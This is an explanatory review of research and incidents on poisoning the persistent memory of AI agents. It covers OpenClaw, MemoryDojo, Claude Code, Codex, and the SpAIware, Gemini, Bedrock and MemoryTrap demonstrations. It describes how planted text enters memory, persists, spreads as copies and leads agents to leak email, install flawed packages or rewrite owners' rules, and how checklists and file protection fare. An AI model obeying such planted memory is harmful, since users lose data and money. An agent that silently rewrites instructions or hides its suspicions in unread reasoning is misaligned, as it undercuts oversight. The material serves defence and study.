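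The results are better evidence of what poisoned state does than of how easily a stranger could create it. The test software sent its prompts over Telegram, a channel owners use to talk to OpenClaw, and an agent has good reason to remember what its owner tells it. In the memory-file cases, the models accepted between 75% and 100% of the false entries. They would be less likely to accept an instruction inside an email. The Capability tests started with the malicious skill already installed, so the first phase could not fail.

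### Defences that live in the same files

Wang and colleagues then tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest attack success rates after poisoning. Each defence added helpful text to one part of the stored state. The Knowledge defence added facts to memory about the consequences of certain actions, such as that refunds are irreversible. The Identity defence added general rules to AGENTS.md, such as asking before acting on outside systems. The Capability defence added a security skill with a checklist for the agent to complete before any consequential action.

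| Attack success rate, Sonnet 4.5 (%) | No poisoning | Capability | Identity | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 26.7 | 88.5 | 85.4 | 89.2 |
| Knowledge defence | 8.3 | 76.9 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Identity defence | 13.3 | 75.4 | 49.2 | 55.0 |
| Capability defence | 1.7 | 63.8 | 9.2 | 17.5 |

The checklist worked best, even against false memories and false profile entries. One of its questions was whether the action traced back to a specific instruction from the owner, and it required the agent to confirm anything based only on stored notes or habits. In effect, the checklist reduced the authority that text gained from being in memory. It could not do this for a hidden script, so attacks through Capability still succeeded 63.8% of the time.

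The checklist also had little effect unless it was in the agent's context. The figures in the table come from sessions that began by loading it. When the researchers only installed the skill and left the agent to open it, attack success was 71.7% for Knowledge, 76.2% for Identity and 83.1% for Capability. The agent did not open the skill even before the sensitive actions listed in the skill's description.

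These figures don't measure how much the defences disrupt ordinary work. The researchers counted a request for confirmation as a successful defence, so an agent that asked about everything would have had a perfect score. All three defences only add text to the model's input, which the model may not follow. OpenClaw describes the safety instructions in its prompt as advisory and recommends tool restrictions, approvals and sandboxes to enforce a rule.

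The evaluation did measure the drawbacks of the fourth defence, file protection. This defence was meant to keep bad entries out of the Knowledge and Identity files. It was another passage in AGENTS.md, not a software lock, and it told the agent to show the owner any change that could affect later sessions and wait for approval before writing it.

| Share of writes completed (%) | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 |
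|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, no protection | 92.6 | 89.5 | 97.4 | 68.4 |
| Malicious, file protection | 16.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Legitimate, no protection | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Legitimate, file protection | 13.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10.0 |

On average, file protection cut malicious writes from 87.0% to 5.0%. It also cut legitimate updates, such as noting a contact's details, from 100% to about 6%. Wang and colleagues see this as a basic trade-off, because an agent learns by writing to the same files that an attacker wants to change, and the models could not distinguish legitimate changes from malicious ones.

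The experiment may overstate that trade-off. The protection told the agent to propose a change and wait, and the researchers counted a write only if the file had changed. Some of the "blocked" legitimate updates may therefore have been proposals that an owner would have quickly approved. Owners would then have to answer frequent requests, which is a less severe problem than an agent that can't learn. But people who get many requests may start approving them without reading, and the experiment didn't test this because it had no owners reviewing proposals.

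### Refusing a rule and removing it

In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied the problem of dealing with bad entries that are already stored, which is separate from keeping them out. They tested Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, in the workspace of a fictional software engineer. They ran ten trials for each combination of model and attack.

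The researchers planted the malicious rules directly in the files after finding it difficult to make the agents do so by showing them outside content. This was difficult even though the workspace's normal instructions encouraged the agent to save anything useful without asking permission. The result fits the view that agents guard these files more closely than ordinary data, and it is a reason not to generalize from the high acceptance rates for false entries in the OpenClaw tests.

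The first of three planted rules was in an instruction file that loads automatically, and it required new code to include a passage that would expose the user's private login key. The second, in a preferences file that the agent chooses to read, required the agent to install an outdated software package with known security flaws. The third, in a general behaviour file, required any financial advice to mention a particular credit card. Because each rule was in a different file, the results can't separate the effect of the rule from that of its location.

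In single sessions, Opus 4.7 never followed the rule about the key and never recommended the card, but it followed the rule about the package in nine trials out of ten. GPT-5.5 also rejected the rule about the key every time, but it installed the package in eight trials and recommended the card in all ten. An outdated package looks like an ordinary project requirement, and a favourite credit card looks like an ordinary preference. The more a planted rule resembles something a user might want, the less evidence a model has that the rule was planted.

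Gadgil and colleagues then ran sequences of three sessions. The first and third sessions each had a task that could trigger the rule, and the second had an unrelated task. They recorded how often the agent followed the rule and whether the rule was still in the stored files at the end.

| Model | Mean attack success (%) | Rule still present at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 43.3 | 86.7 |
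| Opus 4.7 | 26.7 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.7 | 73.3 |

Opus 4.7 had the second-lowest attack success rate and left the most rules in place. It refused to follow the rule about the key in every session but left it in place in all ten sequences. It also refused to follow the rule about the card every time but removed it only once. In one reported example, it identified a rule as a likely injection, ignored it, and asked the user whether to delete it.

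It is reasonable for an agent to ask the user about a file that belongs to somebody else, but the danger lasts until the user answers. The next session might use a cheaper model. Gadgil and colleagues give the example of a user who switches to one when a usage allowance runs low. If Haiku 4.5 took over from Opus 4.7 in this workspace, it would load the same rule about the key, which it followed in eight of ten single-session trials.

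Refusal and removal therefore need separate measurements, because an agent can do well on one and badly on the other. Refusal concerns what the agent does now (y_t), and removal concerns what later sessions inherit (M_t).

GPT-5.2 never installed the outdated package, so the attack success rate for that rule in single sessions, the usual measure, was zero. But it had not recognised the rule as malicious. In one case it copied the requirement into AGENTS.md, a more trusted file that loads automatically, and told the user to install the package.

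In other trials, GPT-5.2 and Haiku 4.5 sometimes deleted the rule about the card, and both Codex models often replaced the rule about the key with a security rule of their own. These changes are also policy mutation. They helped here, but an agent that wrongly suspects an attack may rewrite its owner's instructions.

A falling attack success rate can also make an agent look more resistant than it is. Haiku 4.5 installed the bad package in 80% of first sessions and only 10% of later ones, because by then the package was already installed.

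The effects can also outlast the rule. Haiku 4.5 followed the rule about the key in six of ten first sessions and all ten later ones. Gadgil and colleagues explain that the first session had left the harmful passage in a code file, which the agent later took as a precedent. Deleting the rule from the instruction file would not have deleted that copy. The increase is uncertain because there were only ten trials, and the same first-session test gave a rate of 80% in another part of the study.

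### What a reviewer can and can't see

Deleting a bad rule might not restore an agent's old behaviour. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) explains why. It divides an agent into five layers that can change: the model's original training, its later safety and behaviour training, its written description of itself, its memory, and any changes to its weights while in use. Policy mutation happens in the written self-description and the memory.

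Tallam rates the self-description as easy to observe, because a person can read it, compare versions and restore an old one. Memory is harder to observe. A reviewer can read every entry, as Claude Code's users can with a built-in command, but cannot tell from the entries how much each will influence a later decision. An innocent-looking note may strongly affect one kind of request and have no effect on others. Changes to weights are harder still to observe, because a reviewer can usually detect them only through the agent's behaviour.

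The layers also affect one another. A changed self-description can alter what an agent saves to memory, and those memories stay after someone restores the description. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem, because the longer a change goes unnoticed, the less reversing it will undo.

A small experiment illustrates it. Tallam gave an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini a description that favoured quick, decisive answers, and let it build up memories of users who rewarded that style. Tallam then restored the original, more cautious description but kept the memories. Another model scored the agent's answers to five difficult workplace questions for how strongly they showed the decisive style. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the shift that remained was

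(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

About two-thirds of the change remained even though the visible description was back to normal. The original agent and the restored one differed only in their memory, so something about the memory caused the remaining change. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test used only five questions and one AI judge.

A larger pilot covered ten tasks and models from two companies, and measured the change in the text directly. After the restoration, the answers again remained very different from the originals. But the memory in this pilot was a fixed set of unrelated technical questions and answers. Tallam concedes that any extra text in the context might have had a similar effect, and that the pilot can't show remembered behaviour was the cause. A planned follow-up will compare the memory with neutral filler of the same length.

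Even if people can't see an entry's influence by reading the file, the agent might tell them about it. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller, 2026) tested this with instruction files that discouraged safety checks in code. In the paper's scenario, an attacker gets such a file into a project, perhaps through a proposed change that nobody reviews closely. The developer then asks for ordinary work, and the agent loads the file as project guidance.

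The researchers used 36 programming tasks that covered 12 types of security weakness. They ran two coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and OpenCode with either Qwen 3.8 27B or DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each agent did each task with no file, with a mildly worded file and with a forcefully worded one. They counted a solution as secure if it compiled and an input known to cause a crash no longer triggered the flaw.

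The files had no consistent effect on security. The share of secure solutions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and four of the six changes were improvements. Of 204 pairs of solutions, one with a file and one without, 30 differed in security. The solution with the file was the insecure one in 15 of those 30.

The experiment does not show that such files are harmless, despite the apparent sharp contrast with the OpenClaw results, because it could detect only a large effect. Each agent did each task once per condition, and Santos de Moura and colleagues say that a difference of fewer than six tasks could be chance. The attack was also less direct, since general advice against safety checks has to lead to one particular flaw, while a false backup address leads to one specific action.

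The agents differed much more in what they told the developer. Claude Code named the file in about two-thirds of its final messages. In one, it explained that it had left out extra checks because of an instruction in the project's file, and warned that malformed input could still cause a fault. The code was insecure, but a developer who read the message would have known about the problem and its source.

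OpenCode's references to the file appeared almost only in its reasoning, the text a model produces before its answer, which a developer may never open. The reasoning described the file as an attack in 18 sessions, but the final message mentioned the file in only four of these. Recognising the attack did not reliably protect the code. In one session, DeepSeek's reasoning included a description of the file as adversarial and a plan to ignore it, but the resulting code was insecure, while the version written without the file was secure.

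Santos de Moura and colleagues want vendors to make agents name every memory file that shaped a piece of code and report any suspicion about it. This would help developers who read these reports, but a model's account of what influenced its behaviour is unreliable. They therefore also advise developers to review memory files as carefully as code and to run security tests on what the agent produces.

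## How does a planted instruction enter memory, and how long does it last?

Memory poisoning works only if some version of the malicious text enters memory, returns in a later session and leads the model to act. Where an attack fails depends largely on how the memory is designed and on whether the agent chooses what to save or software saves everything automatically.

### From one email to a habit

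After a session in which the assistant reads the email with the false invoice preference, the memory software might save the whole session record, including the email, or have a language model pick out what seems important. The instruction survives if the model notes that the user likes invoices copied to an outside address, but not if its summary mentions only "an email about invoices".

A later request about an invoice would probably retrieve that note. If the model follows it, the record of that session becomes a second memory entry supporting the false preference.

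Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, call the stages injection, persistence, incorporation and activation. They tested five models in an agent similar to OpenClaw, which uses tools to write to its memory and files. On average, the agent stored the malicious content in 77.4% of cases. Stored content reached the model in a later session 86.3% of the time, and the model then acted on it 64.6% of the time. All four stages succeeded in 41.9% of cases. Each test began by giving the agent an adversarial request, so instructions in a stranger's email would probably get into memory less often.

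Models with similar overall results could fail at different stages. In the online-shopping tests, GLM-5.1 stored the planted content only 37% of the time but acted on it whenever it was retrieved. Llama 3.1 8B stored it 96% of the time and acted on it in about 40% of the cases where it was retrieved. The attacker's aim mattered even more. Across all the tests, attempts to plant false facts succeeded in 73.6% of cases, and attempts to change the agent's preferences in only 6.8%.

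### What different memory systems keep

MemoryDojo, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, compares five open-source memory systems. All five receive the same kind of record when a session ends, but they store and retrieve it differently.

| System | What it stores | What it gives the model later |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | Facts that a language model extracts from the session | Up to 20 facts that match the request |
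| A-MEM | A note for each session, linked to related notes | Up to 5 notes, including linked ones |
| Graphiti | The session's text, and a graph of people and things with the relations between them | Up to 10 relations from the graph |
| Letta | A core block, past conversations and an archive | The core block every time, plus up to 5 results from each of two searches |
| Memora | Facts linked to the text of the sessions they came from | Matching facts, often with the linked text |

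Mem0 can fail to store a planted instruction because its extraction step may not extract it as a fact worth keeping. Graphiti can store an instruction but never return it to the model. In one inspected banking run, Graphiti had stored the malicious text word for word, but the relations it returned did not include that text.

When a harmless fact matches the user's request, Memora can follow the fact's link to the original session and retrieve the malicious text stored there. Letta's core block is the most valuable target for an attacker because it is in the model's context whatever the user asks.

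### One poisoned tool result

MemoryDojo combines tasks from AgentDojo's four domains, such as banking and travel, into 155 trajectories. Each trajectory is a sequence of sessions that share one memory, including between 3 and 60 task sessions. Of the 155, 93 use tasks from a single domain, 31 mix the four domains, and 31 add a long history of harmless conversations before the same mixed tasks.

In each run, the researchers add the malicious text to one tool result, usually in the first session. The text is meant to make the agent take one specific action, such as transferring $10 to a certain account or recommending a certain hotel. In the main experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna is the model in both the agent and the memory system.

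The benchmark measures each stage:

- The storage rate is the share of runs in which memory holds some version of the malicious text after the session that introduced it. Another language model judges this, and a reworded version or a fragment counts.
- The retrieval rate is the share of later tasks for which the memory system returns some version of the text.
- Success given retrieval is the share of those tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.
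- The share of later tasks affected counts the attacker's successes among all later tasks.
- The share of runs affected counts runs with at least one such success.

The session with the poisoned tool result doesn't count as a later task. Success there has its own column, "immediate success". These are the results for ordinary payloads, meaning malicious text that the researchers had not optimised, on the single-domain trajectories:

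| System (%) | Immediate success | Storage | Retrieval | Success given retrieval | Later tasks affected | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25.3 | 98.9 | 89.8 | 23.4 | 21.0 | 45.7 |
| Graphiti | 23.1 | 98.4 | 33.4 | 23.2 | 7.8 | 24.7 |
| Letta | 24.2 | 98.9 | 64.9 | 23.6 | 15.3 | 16.7 |
| Mem0 | 21.0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 13.9 | 7.9 | 14.5 |
| Memora | 23.1 | 97.9 | 86.2 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 38.7 |

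The share of later tasks affected equals the retrieval rate times the success rate given retrieval:

A-MEM: 0.898 × 0.234 ≈ 0.21

Graphiti: 0.334 × 0.232 ≈ 0.08

In principle, the sum also needs a term for tasks in which the agent carried out the attack without retrieving the text. The product matches the measured rate for all five systems, so that term is zero here, and the attacker could reach later sessions only through memory.

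A-MEM and Graphiti stored the planted text about equally often, and the model followed it about equally often once it was retrieved. Graphiti's users were safer because its search returned the text for a third of later tasks, while A-MEM's returned it for nine-tenths. Agents with Graphiti also completed 80.5% of their legitimate tasks, the highest share of the five systems, compared with 72.3% for A-MEM.

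Systems can rank differently in the last two columns of the table. Letta had about twice Mem0's share of later tasks affected but a similar share of runs affected, so its failures were concentrated in a few runs. A-MEM's failures were spread over nearly half of all runs. The share of runs matters more when an attacker needs only one bank transfer, while the share of tasks better indicates how many invoices would leak.

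When the researchers optimised payloads for each memory system, the share of later tasks affected rose in all five systems. It rose from 21.0% to 44.0% for A-MEM and from 15.3% to 46.3% for Letta, but only from 7.8% to 9.3% for Graphiti. Some of the optimised payloads were less effective in the session where the agent first read them. With Graphiti, immediate success fell from 23.1% to 4.3% even though the later effect grew, so a security test that stopped after one session would have shown an improvement in security.

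The choice of model matters at least as much as the memory system. With GPT-5.4-mini and the same optimised payloads, the immediate success rate was 48% to 72%, far higher than with Luna. But the planted text then affected only 0.3% of later tasks with Graphiti, compared with 48.7% with Memora. An agent that often obeys planted text on first reading may not obey it when the text is retrieved from memory.

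### Copies of the instruction

A planted instruction can last because the original entry stays in memory, which Yang and colleagues call persistence, or because the system makes new entries from it, which they call propagation. They find the original entries by comparing memory before and after the poisoned session. They count malicious text that later appears in any other entry as propagation.

The table divides up the later tasks in which a system returned malicious text, again for ordinary payloads.

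| System (%) | Original entries only | Copies only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60.3 | 8.0 | 31.7 |
| Graphiti | 81.9 | 5.5 | 12.7 |
| Letta | 77.3 | 1.7 | 21.0 |
| Mem0 | 78.1 | 0.9 | 21.0 |
| Memora | 62.4 | 6.6 | 31.1 |

The original entry was usually present, but A-MEM also returned a copy in about 40% of these tasks, rising to about 63% with the optimised payloads. Deleting only the original would often have left a copy behind.

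MemoryDojo probably understates how fast copies of a planted instruction can spread. It leaves retrieved memories out of the record it saves after each session, so old entries aren't copied just because they were retrieved. The copies it counts come from the agent's actions and responses, or from the system's rewriting of older notes. A product that saved the whole context, including retrieved memories, could also copy entries each time it retrieved them.

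Yang and colleagues suggest that several copies of an instruction in memory can make it look like an established requirement. Payloads that produced more copies also led the model to obey more often, which fits this explanation, but those payloads could have increased obedience in some other way.

### How long it lasts

In the mixed-domain trajectories, the malicious text affected a smaller share of later tasks as more sessions passed for A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora. For Letta, the share stayed at about 15% even when more than 30 sessions had passed since the poisoning, which is consistent with Letta's use of a core memory block that the model sees every time.

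The planted instruction also did less damage outside the domain it was meant for. With Memora, it affected 24.0% of later tasks in that domain and 3.2% of tasks in other domains. Memora still returned the text for 71% of the tasks in other domains, so the model usually saw the irrelevant instruction and ignored it.

All of these agents started with an empty memory. To test agents that had been in use for a while, Yang and colleagues loaded each memory with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation before starting the same mixed tasks. These runs are fairly compared with the mixed-domain runs that had no history. The researchers do not specify whether the two sets of runs used ordinary or optimised payloads.

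| System (%) | Retrieval, no history | Retrieval, with history | Later tasks affected, no history | Later tasks affected, with history | Runs affected, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0 | 38.0 | 8.2 | 4.7 | 31.5 |
| Graphiti | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 12.9 |
| Letta | 55.7 | 7.9 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mem0 | 38.0 | 19.4 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 21.8 |
| Memora | 74.4 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 5.3 | 45.2 |

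When the systems already held other memories, the share of later tasks affected fell for all of them, and Letta went from the most affected to the least, at zero. Storage hardly changed, and Letta still held some version of the text in 96% of runs. But hundreds of older messages could now take the text's place in the model's context. Letta's background software also selects what goes in the core block, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories made it less likely to put the malicious text there.

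Letta's rate of zero comes from 124 runs, and a true rate of one run in fifty would still produce no cases about 8% of the time. For the other systems, a low rate per task can still affect many runs. Memora's rate was 5.3% of tasks, but nearly half of its runs were affected.

In single-domain runs with optimised payloads, planting the malicious text in the middle session instead of the first cut the share of later tasks affected from 46.3% to 6.7% for Letta, but raised it from 21.0% to 25.0% for Mem0. The figures are only roughly comparable because fewer sessions remain after the midpoint, which gives the instruction less time to fade.

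In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the decline over shorter gaps. They exposed Claude Code to a false rule for ranking options, then gave it zero, two or four unrelated sessions before the test. When the agent had stored the rule, it followed it in 70% of cases with no sessions in between and 60% after four with GPT-5 as the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate fell from 62.5% to 50%.

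The decline was an average and did not happen in every case. With each model, nine cases succeeded when tested immediately but failed after four sessions, while three did the opposite. A single test in which a stored rule has no effect therefore doesn't prove that the rule has stopped working. Piet and colleagues also found planted memories that still worked after 100 harmless sessions.

All these studies measure persistence in sessions rather than days. None of the five designs makes entries expire with age, so an agent that runs twice a month could carry a planted instruction for about two years before reaching its fiftieth session.

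### Four ways for text to get in

MemoryDojo fixes the way that text enters memory and varies the system that stores it. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, looked at the entry routes themselves. They identify four:

- An instruction in the text tells the agent to save something.
- The agent's standing instructions tell it to save useful information, and it judges that the text qualifies.
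- The harness summarises a long conversation into memory, usually when the context is full or the session ends.
- The agent turns a task it has completed into a reusable skill.

Dash and colleagues trace the danger to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data or track who supplied what. Two more are in the prompts, which contain vague rules about what to save and no instruction for the summariser to treat outside text differently.

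The other five are in the surrounding system. Nothing checks an entry between the decision to save it and the save itself, and text from every source shares one context. Outside text can influence when the harness makes its summary. Nothing inspects new skills, and an agent that improves its own skills may take each error-free run as proof that a malicious step belongs in the skill. A false step in a skill becomes part of how the agent does the job, whereas a false preference only informs its decisions.

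The researchers divided attacks into six classes and tested them with 3,240 cases on OpenClaw and HERMES, an agent from Nous Research that can write its own skills. Both agents ran GPT-OSS-120B with their default memory settings. In the table, "acted on" is the share of stored entries that changed the agent's behaviour in a follow-up session. "Both" is the product of the two rates, which gives the share of all cases in which the attack worked from start to finish.

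| Attack class (%) | OpenClaw: stored | Acted on | Both | HERMES: stored | Acted on | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to save | 18.3 | 44.2 | 8.1 | 42.7 | 86.3 | 36.8 |
| Command that depends on a routine user reply | 67.9 | 13.8 | 9.4 | 76.0 | 92.8 | 70.5 |
| Repeated claim that survives a summary | 45.1 | 11.3 | 5.1 | 85.2 | 69.9 | 59.5 |
| False fact, with no command | 8.3 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 64.5 | 42.1 | 27.2 |
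| False record of a past success | 31.7 | 11.7 | 3.7 | 73.3 | 35.5 | 26.0 |
| Malicious step in a new skill | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58.3 | 61.7 | 36.0 |

HERMES stored malicious content about twice as often as OpenClaw, but complete attacks on HERMES succeeded about eight times as often across the five classes that apply to both agents. Dash and colleagues attribute this difference to how each agent reads its memory. HERMES copies its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. They describe OpenClaw as retrieving memories only when the agent searches for them. That matches how OpenClaw handles daily notes, but according to its documentation, the main memory file loads automatically.

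A false fact contains no command, so an agent stores it only if it looks worth remembering. Of the two agents, OpenClaw stored 8.3% of false facts and HERMES stored 64.5%, although both used the same model. HERMES has a more permissive policy on what to save, which helps it on long projects but also makes it easier to poison.

The experiment covers only one model. In the email, Slack and web tasks, Dash and colleagues placed the malicious text beside the user's request and labelled it as untrusted outside data. A real agent would find such text in a tool result, perhaps with no label. Their "attack success rate" also measures only whether the instruction was stored in memory, so their 50% average is not comparable with most other published rates.

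### Software that records and agents that decide

MemoryDojo found malicious text in memory in about 98% of runs for four of its five systems. This seems to conflict with Gadgil and colleagues, who say that outside content rarely causes an agent to overwrite its own memory files.

In MemoryDojo, the agent doesn't choose what to save. After each session, software passes the full record to the memory system, including the tool result containing the planted instruction. A-MEM, for example, writes a note about every session, whatever it contains. A high storage rate therefore doesn't mean that the model treated the text as true. The agent followed the instruction immediately in only about a quarter of the same runs.

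In the tests by Gadgil and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex had to choose to edit a file, so a model that distrusted a piece of text could decline to save it. The evidence that these agents rarely save such text is also weak. It comes from an initial exploration that the researchers mention in a footnote, without giving the number of attempts or the success rate. They treat how malicious text reaches the files as outside the scope of their study.

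Other experiments show that agents often choose to save malicious text, especially when the task encourages saving. In the main MemHarmBench study, OpenClaw and Claude Code stored between 75% and 92% of false rules from outside content. But the user's request told the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and the agent got another chance if it stored nothing the first time.

In a smaller test that came closer to ordinary use, Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 5.5, ranked products from a web page where one seller's image contained a false rule. It saved the rule to memory in 52.5% of cases. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) likewise reports that outside content led ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models to write false memories.

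*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of models. Leong tested 29 hosted models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that could write to memory only by calling a save tool. The user asked the agent to look up compliance rules in a document store and save any it found. One document contained a false rule about forwarding email to an outside address.

Seventeen of the models stored the attacker's address in every run. Four never did, not counting Claude Opus 5, because a content filter ended its sessions before it could choose whether to save the address. One of the four, GPT-5.6-Luna, called the save tool in all ten of its runs but never saved the address. In MemoryDojo, the same model had malicious text in its memory after nearly every run with four of the five systems. The attacks and scoring differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it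 supports the view that automatic recording removes a chance for the model to reject the text.

Leong also shows why storage and action need separate measurements. GPT-5.4 stored the false rule in all 40 runs, but it never sent anything to the attacker when the user later asked for a draft email. When Leong changed the later request to supply the content and ask the agent to send the email, GPT-5.4 included the attacker in all 20 runs. It had sent nothing earlier because the drafting task gave it no reason to send an email, not because it had rejected the rule.

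How a model records a planted instruction can matter as much as whether it records it. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes saved the false rule as a plain instruction and sometimes saved a warning about it or a note to verify it first. In runs where the user asked them to send an email, the agents leaked the email in 11 of the 17 cases where memory held a plain instruction, and in none of the 23 where it held a warning, a request for verification or no mention of the address.

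## What has happened in deployed products?

Attacks on agent memory have also reached commercial products, but news coverage often mixes up three kinds of evidence:

- In a demonstration, researchers attack a product using accounts or systems they control. This proves that the attack was possible. EchoLeak, SalesBleed and ReLeak were demonstrations.
- In an observed attempt, somebody aims an attack at real users or their agents. It may have failed every time.
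- Confirmed harm requires a victim who lost something and evidence that the attack caused the loss.

Most public evidence on memory poisoning consists of demonstrations and observed attempts.

### Demonstrations: four poisoned memories

| Product | What the researchers stored | What it did later | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT app for Mac (2024) | An instruction to send conversations to an outside server | Leaked the messages and replies in every new chat | OpenAI closed the outbound channel but still allowed the memory writes |
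| Gemini (February 2025) | False personal details, including an age of 102 | Gemini gave the false age when asked | Google had announced no fix when the researcher published |
| Test travel bot on Amazon Bedrock Agents (October 2025) | An instruction to send out the user's data | Leaked the details of a later booking | Nothing; Amazon pointed to protections that the researchers had left off |
| Claude Code (2026) | False rules about secure coding | Advised putting a secret key in shared code, with no warning | Anthropic took user memories out of the system prompt |

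Johann Rehberger, who had earlier shown the image leak on Bing, built the ChatGPT attack and named it SpAIware. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, explains how the attack combined two known flaws. OpenAI had known since April 2023 that ChatGPT could leak data by loading an image. In December 2023 it added a check on web addresses, but only to the web version. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and new Mac and Android apps launched with the same flaw. ChatGPT later gained a memory, and in May 2024 Rehberger reported that a website could write false entries to it. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security one.

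A month later Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration that combined the two. The user asks ChatGPT to look at a malicious web page, and text on the page makes ChatGPT save an instruction. In every later chat, ChatGPT follows the instruction and loads an image from an address that contains the conversation. The image can be invisible. A single visit to the page exposes whatever the user types from then on. OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024, 17 months after the first report about images.

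The fix did not stop websites and documents from writing to ChatGPT's memory. An instruction planted before the update would presumably have stayed there and could have worked again if another outbound channel opened.

Google had made a similar choice with Gemini. Techzine reports that Google responded to earlier leaks by restricting how Gemini displayed links. Once there was no known way left to get data out, Google did nothing more about the underlying injection problem.

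Gemini did restrict memory writes by generally avoiding sensitive tools while it handled untrusted text. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how instructions in a document bypassed this restriction by delaying the write until the user's next reply, so that Gemini treated it as the user's request. Rehberger had reported that weakness to Google more than a year earlier.

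Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of Rehberger's attack as low. Those ratings are defensible for the attack he demonstrated, since the user had to upload the document and keep chatting, Gemini displayed a notice when it saved the entry, and no data left the product. They are less convincing for a false entry about a medical condition or a bank account, which could do damage without any leak.

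The Bedrock case is further from a deployed product, because Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built the travel bot itself on Amazon's platform. It switched memory on and left off an optional filter called Guardrails. In the attack, the user is persuaded to give the bot a web address. The page contains text aimed at the model call that later summarises the session, so nothing odd appears in the chat. The summary then includes the attacker's instruction and becomes part of the bot's system instructions in later sessions. When the user returns days later to book a trip, the bot makes the booking but also sends the booking details to the attacker in a web address.

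Developers can set the platform to keep such summaries for up to 365 days. Unit 42 describes the problem as a general weakness of language models, not a flaw in Bedrock. It accepts Amazon's view that Guardrails and another built-in check can stop this particular attack, but reports no test with them switched on.

Cisco's attack on Claude Code requires much more access than a stranger's email would give. The user asks Claude Code to set up a software project and agrees to install the project's packages, one of which runs the attacker's code. That code overwrites the memory file of every project on the computer and changes the agent's global settings. It also turns the memory feature back on at each launch, in case the user has disabled it.

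In version 2.1.50, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt, which lowers their authority but does not stop a program from changing the memory files. Anthropic told Cisco that it trusts anything running as the user, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. This is reasonable, because code with that access could steal the user's files without involving Claude at all. But poisoned memory also lets an attacker give bad advice that appears to come from the user's own assistant and continues in unrelated projects.

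Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with one of the Cisco researchers, calls the attack MemoryTrap and describes it as spreading between users. Cisco's write-up demonstrates it across sessions and projects on one machine, and mentions only as a possibility that an attacker could spread bad practices to teammates.

### How many published attacks persist?

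Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, reviewed 36 attacks published between February 2023 and January 2026, most of them demonstrations. They argue that malicious prompts have become a kind of malware, which they call promptware, and they record which of seven stages each attack included. One stage is persistence, meaning that the malicious text survives to act again. These are the counts from their main table:

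| Period | Attacks reviewed | Attacks with persistence |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 12 |
| Total | 36 | 17 |

The paper's text gives five for 2024 in one place and six in another, so the total is 17 or 18.

Six of these 17 attacks, including SpAIware, put text into the application's own long-term memory, so six of 36 is the closest figure for memory poisoning. In nine others, including EchoLeak, the malicious text stayed in an outside source, such as an email or a shared document, and acted again only when the agent retrieved it. Of the remaining two, one used a code repository and the other, Reprompt, lasted only for a session.

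One of those six, from October 2024, stored an instruction that made ChatGPT keep fetching new commands from a page the attacker could edit. The attacker could then change what the memory entry did without getting the user to open anything else. Brodt and colleagues found only one other attack, Reprompt, that received new commands through prompts in this way.

Among the attacks Brodt and colleagues selected, the share with persistence rose from none in 2023 to 57% in the latest period. This is partly because products added features that attackers could poison, such as ChatGPT's memory. Brodt and colleagues also chose prominent cases, so the rise is poor evidence of how often users face such attacks.

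### Observed attempts by ordinary companies

Some of the best evidence of real attempts involves advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that businesses were trying to plant favourable entries about themselves in the memories of people's AI assistants. A company puts a button on its website that offers to summarise the page with AI. Clicking it opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for the summary but also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products. Unlike instructions in an email, this text arrives as the user's own message, so the assistant has good reason to obey it.

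Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. The report's summary gives "over 50" prompts and 14 industries. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, gives the figure as over 50 companies, apparently by confusing prompts with companies. The true extent could be larger or smaller than these numbers suggest, because the sample leaves out any button whose link nobody emailed.

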